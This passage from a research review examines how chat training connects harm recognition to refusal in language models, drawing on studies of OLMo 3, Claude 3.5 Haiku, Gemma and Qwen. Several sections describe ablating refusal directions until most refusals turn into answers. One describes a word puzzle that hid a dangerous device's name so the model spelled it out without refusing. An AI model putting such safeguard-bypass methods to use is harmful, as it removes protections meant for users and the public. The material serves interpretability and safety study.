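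For harm, they trained a linear classifier on each step's output. For refusal, they read the residual stream $h$ as though it were the model's final output, with a score $z_t(h)$ for each token $t$, and compared refusal words $R$ with compliance words $C$:

$$E(h) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(h)} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(h)}$$

The change in $E$ over a step measures how far that step moves the model toward a refusal. Subtracting the average change on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones leaves the part of the change that depends on whether the request is harmful.

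Classifiers could already detect harm in the base models, and post-training didn't systematically improve detection. But the harm-dependent push toward refusal from the MLPs grew in all 18 pairs, while the push from attention grew in 12. The table shows how the MLPs' contribution changed.

| MLP measurement | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Push toward refusal words, relative to control words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
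| Opposing push, as a share of the push toward refusal | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Share of the push toward refusal from the last quarter of layers | 23.0% | 63.9% |

The value of 1.10 in the first row means the base models' MLPs favoured refusal words only slightly more than unrelated ones. This supports the connection account over the strengthening account, because it suggests that most base models had little specific refusal mechanism to amplify. But base models may refuse in words that aren't on the list, which would make their mechanism look weaker than it is.

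The comparison also used a chat template for the post-trained models but not for the base models. Weng and colleagues repeated it with identical inputs on six model pairs. The MLP contribution still grew in all six, although its distribution over layers varied.

The timing also supports a separation between recognising harm and deciding to refuse. In six Qwen models that write out their reasoning, classifiers could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs' push toward refusal stayed weak until just before the visible answer began, then rose sharply.

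### A new refusal direction in OLMo 3

OLMo 3 has public checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can follow both representations over time. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked a three-dimensional space of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text in the 7-billion-parameter version. The directions had a cosine of 0.869 with their final form after only 1,000 steps of pretraining, and 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them to a cosine of 0.757, and later stages barely changed them.

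The refusal direction had no similar history in pretraining. The finished model's direction had a cosine of just 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model. Noise can't explain the low value, because each direction was almost identical when estimated from different halves of the prompts. Late in pretraining, the cosine with the finished model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

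Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training builds the refusal direction almost from scratch. The angle favours this account for the refusal step. But Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model refused 56% of unsafe XSTest prompts, so it already had some way of refusing. Ablating the base model's direction in the finished model would show whether that mechanism still contributes to refusal.

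In a causal experiment on OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson copied larger and larger parts of the moral space between 42 pairs of matched requests. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single direction associated with harm. About three-quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the moral space. Post-training therefore seems to have connected a new refusal step to a narrow signal of harm, with little use of the model's wider moral concepts. In a less thorough test of Llama 3.1, refusal depended on broader moral content.

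### General harm features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A single direction can combine many distinct concepts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for those concepts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million features, each active only on certain inputs. They traced which features contributed to a given output token and checked the main links by changing those features in the original model. For refusals, they traced back from the word "I", because Claude usually begins refusals with a first-person apology.

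One group of features responds to particular harms, such as backdoors in software, and is active mostly on text like that used in pretraining. These features feed into a second, more general group, which responds to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation between a person and an assistant. The general features then promote a refusal.

In a direct test of this link, researchers hid the name of a dangerous device in a word puzzle, and the model spelled it out without refusing. When they strengthened a feature for making such a device, the general harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse at once. Strengthening only the features for the device's name never made refusal the most likely response. The model apparently needs to combine the topic with the request before the general features become active.

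Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches many separate categories of harm, and that fine-tuning connects them to form general harmful-request features. This is close to the connection account, but the evidence about training is indirect because they analysed one finished model and didn't trace the same features in its base version. They also report that feature sets trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. Refusal could arise later, or the data could simply have contained few refusals for the features to represent. Their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

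### Features that belong mainly to the chat model

Crosscoders compare a base model and its chat version directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained one on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder learns a single set of features for both models. Feature $j$ has one activation $f_j$ for a given input, but a separate direction in each model:

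$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the reconstructed activation and $c$ is a constant vector. A feature whose base direction is close to zero helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as chat-only when its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

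They found 134 chat-only features and 62,373 that both models shared. An older training method produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features, but by their measure 67% of these were also present in the base model. The older method penalises the length of every direction, which can shrink a weak base direction to zero even when the base model uses the concept.

Five of the chat-only features the researchers describe concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another responds to stereotypes, and a third becomes active after the model has refused. When the researchers added the first feature while the chat model read a question about making cheese, the model said it couldn't give instructions and cited safety. Adding the stereotype feature at five times that strength produced a warning about stereotypes. In both cases the model went on to discuss cheesemaking, so neither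 feature controls refusal completely.

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. A chat-only feature for harmful requests resembles the general features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even if the base model lacks such a feature, a linear classifier could still detect harm by adding up many specific features.

This evidence about training is more direct than the Claude study's because it includes the base model. It favours the connection and construction accounts over simple strengthening, but doesn't show which of the two is right. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs. The chat-only features also don't show that refusal is new, because *Base LLMs refuse too* found refusals that depended on the chat model's direction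 in the larger Gemma 2 9B base model.

### Eleven refusal directions with a common part

The refusal part isn't a single thing either. Joad and colleagues compared their 11 refusal directions, which differ in angle, in a test where each model initially refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the 11 directions raised both rates to at least 92% in Gemma 2 9B. The effect varied more in other models. The direction for incomplete requests raised refusals of harmful requests only to 65% in Llama 3 8B and left them at 50% in an older Qwen model.

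The results in Gemma may be nearly identical partly because the intervention was strong. When every direction produces refusals almost all the time, the refusal rate can't show which direction has the larger effect. The wording of the refusals did differ, with directions from requests that treat the model as a person producing emphatic statements that it isn't human, and directions from incomplete requests producing short expressions of confusion.

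Ablation revealed larger differences. The table gives the share of refusals that ablation turned into answers on a pool of different kinds of request.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (range over 11) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A shared component explains why the mixture works better. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared vector and a specific one of equal length, and that all these vectors are perpendicular. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, within the range measured in Gemma. Ablating one direction leaves half of the gap along the shared vector. Averaging all 11 directions keeps the shared vector but shrinks the specific part, so ablating the average leaves one-twelfth of that gap.

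Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger number were specific to a topic or style. In the table, the general safety direction turned only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals into answers. This is hard to reconcile with results elsewhere in the paper, where ablating the direction largely ended safety refusals. The test prompts differ, but that doesn't seem enough to explain such a large gap.

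All of these models had finished their chat training, so the results don't favour any of the three accounts. The shared core could be an older refusal mechanism that training strengthened, a new one that training created, or a common endpoint to which training connected several older concepts.

The results limit what it means for two models or languages to share "the" refusal direction. Suppose two models have the same harm vector but perpendicular refusal vectors, all of equal length. Their differences in means would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though they refuse in unrelated ways. The cosine would be the same if they shared the refusal vector and had perpendicular harm vectors. So we can't tell from a moderate similarity alone whether safety training reused the harm vector or the refusal vector.

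Successful ablation is better evidence that two settings share part of a refusal mechanism, but only for the kind of refusal tested. Ablating the English direction reduces refusals of harmful requests in many languages, but it may have less effect when a model replies in Bashkir that it doesn't understand the question.

A more specific comparison would use two directions, one extracted at the end of the request and the other from harmful requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and test each across languages or training stages. Models often recognise harm without refusing in low-resource languages, so these languages would supply many of the answered requests that English data lack.
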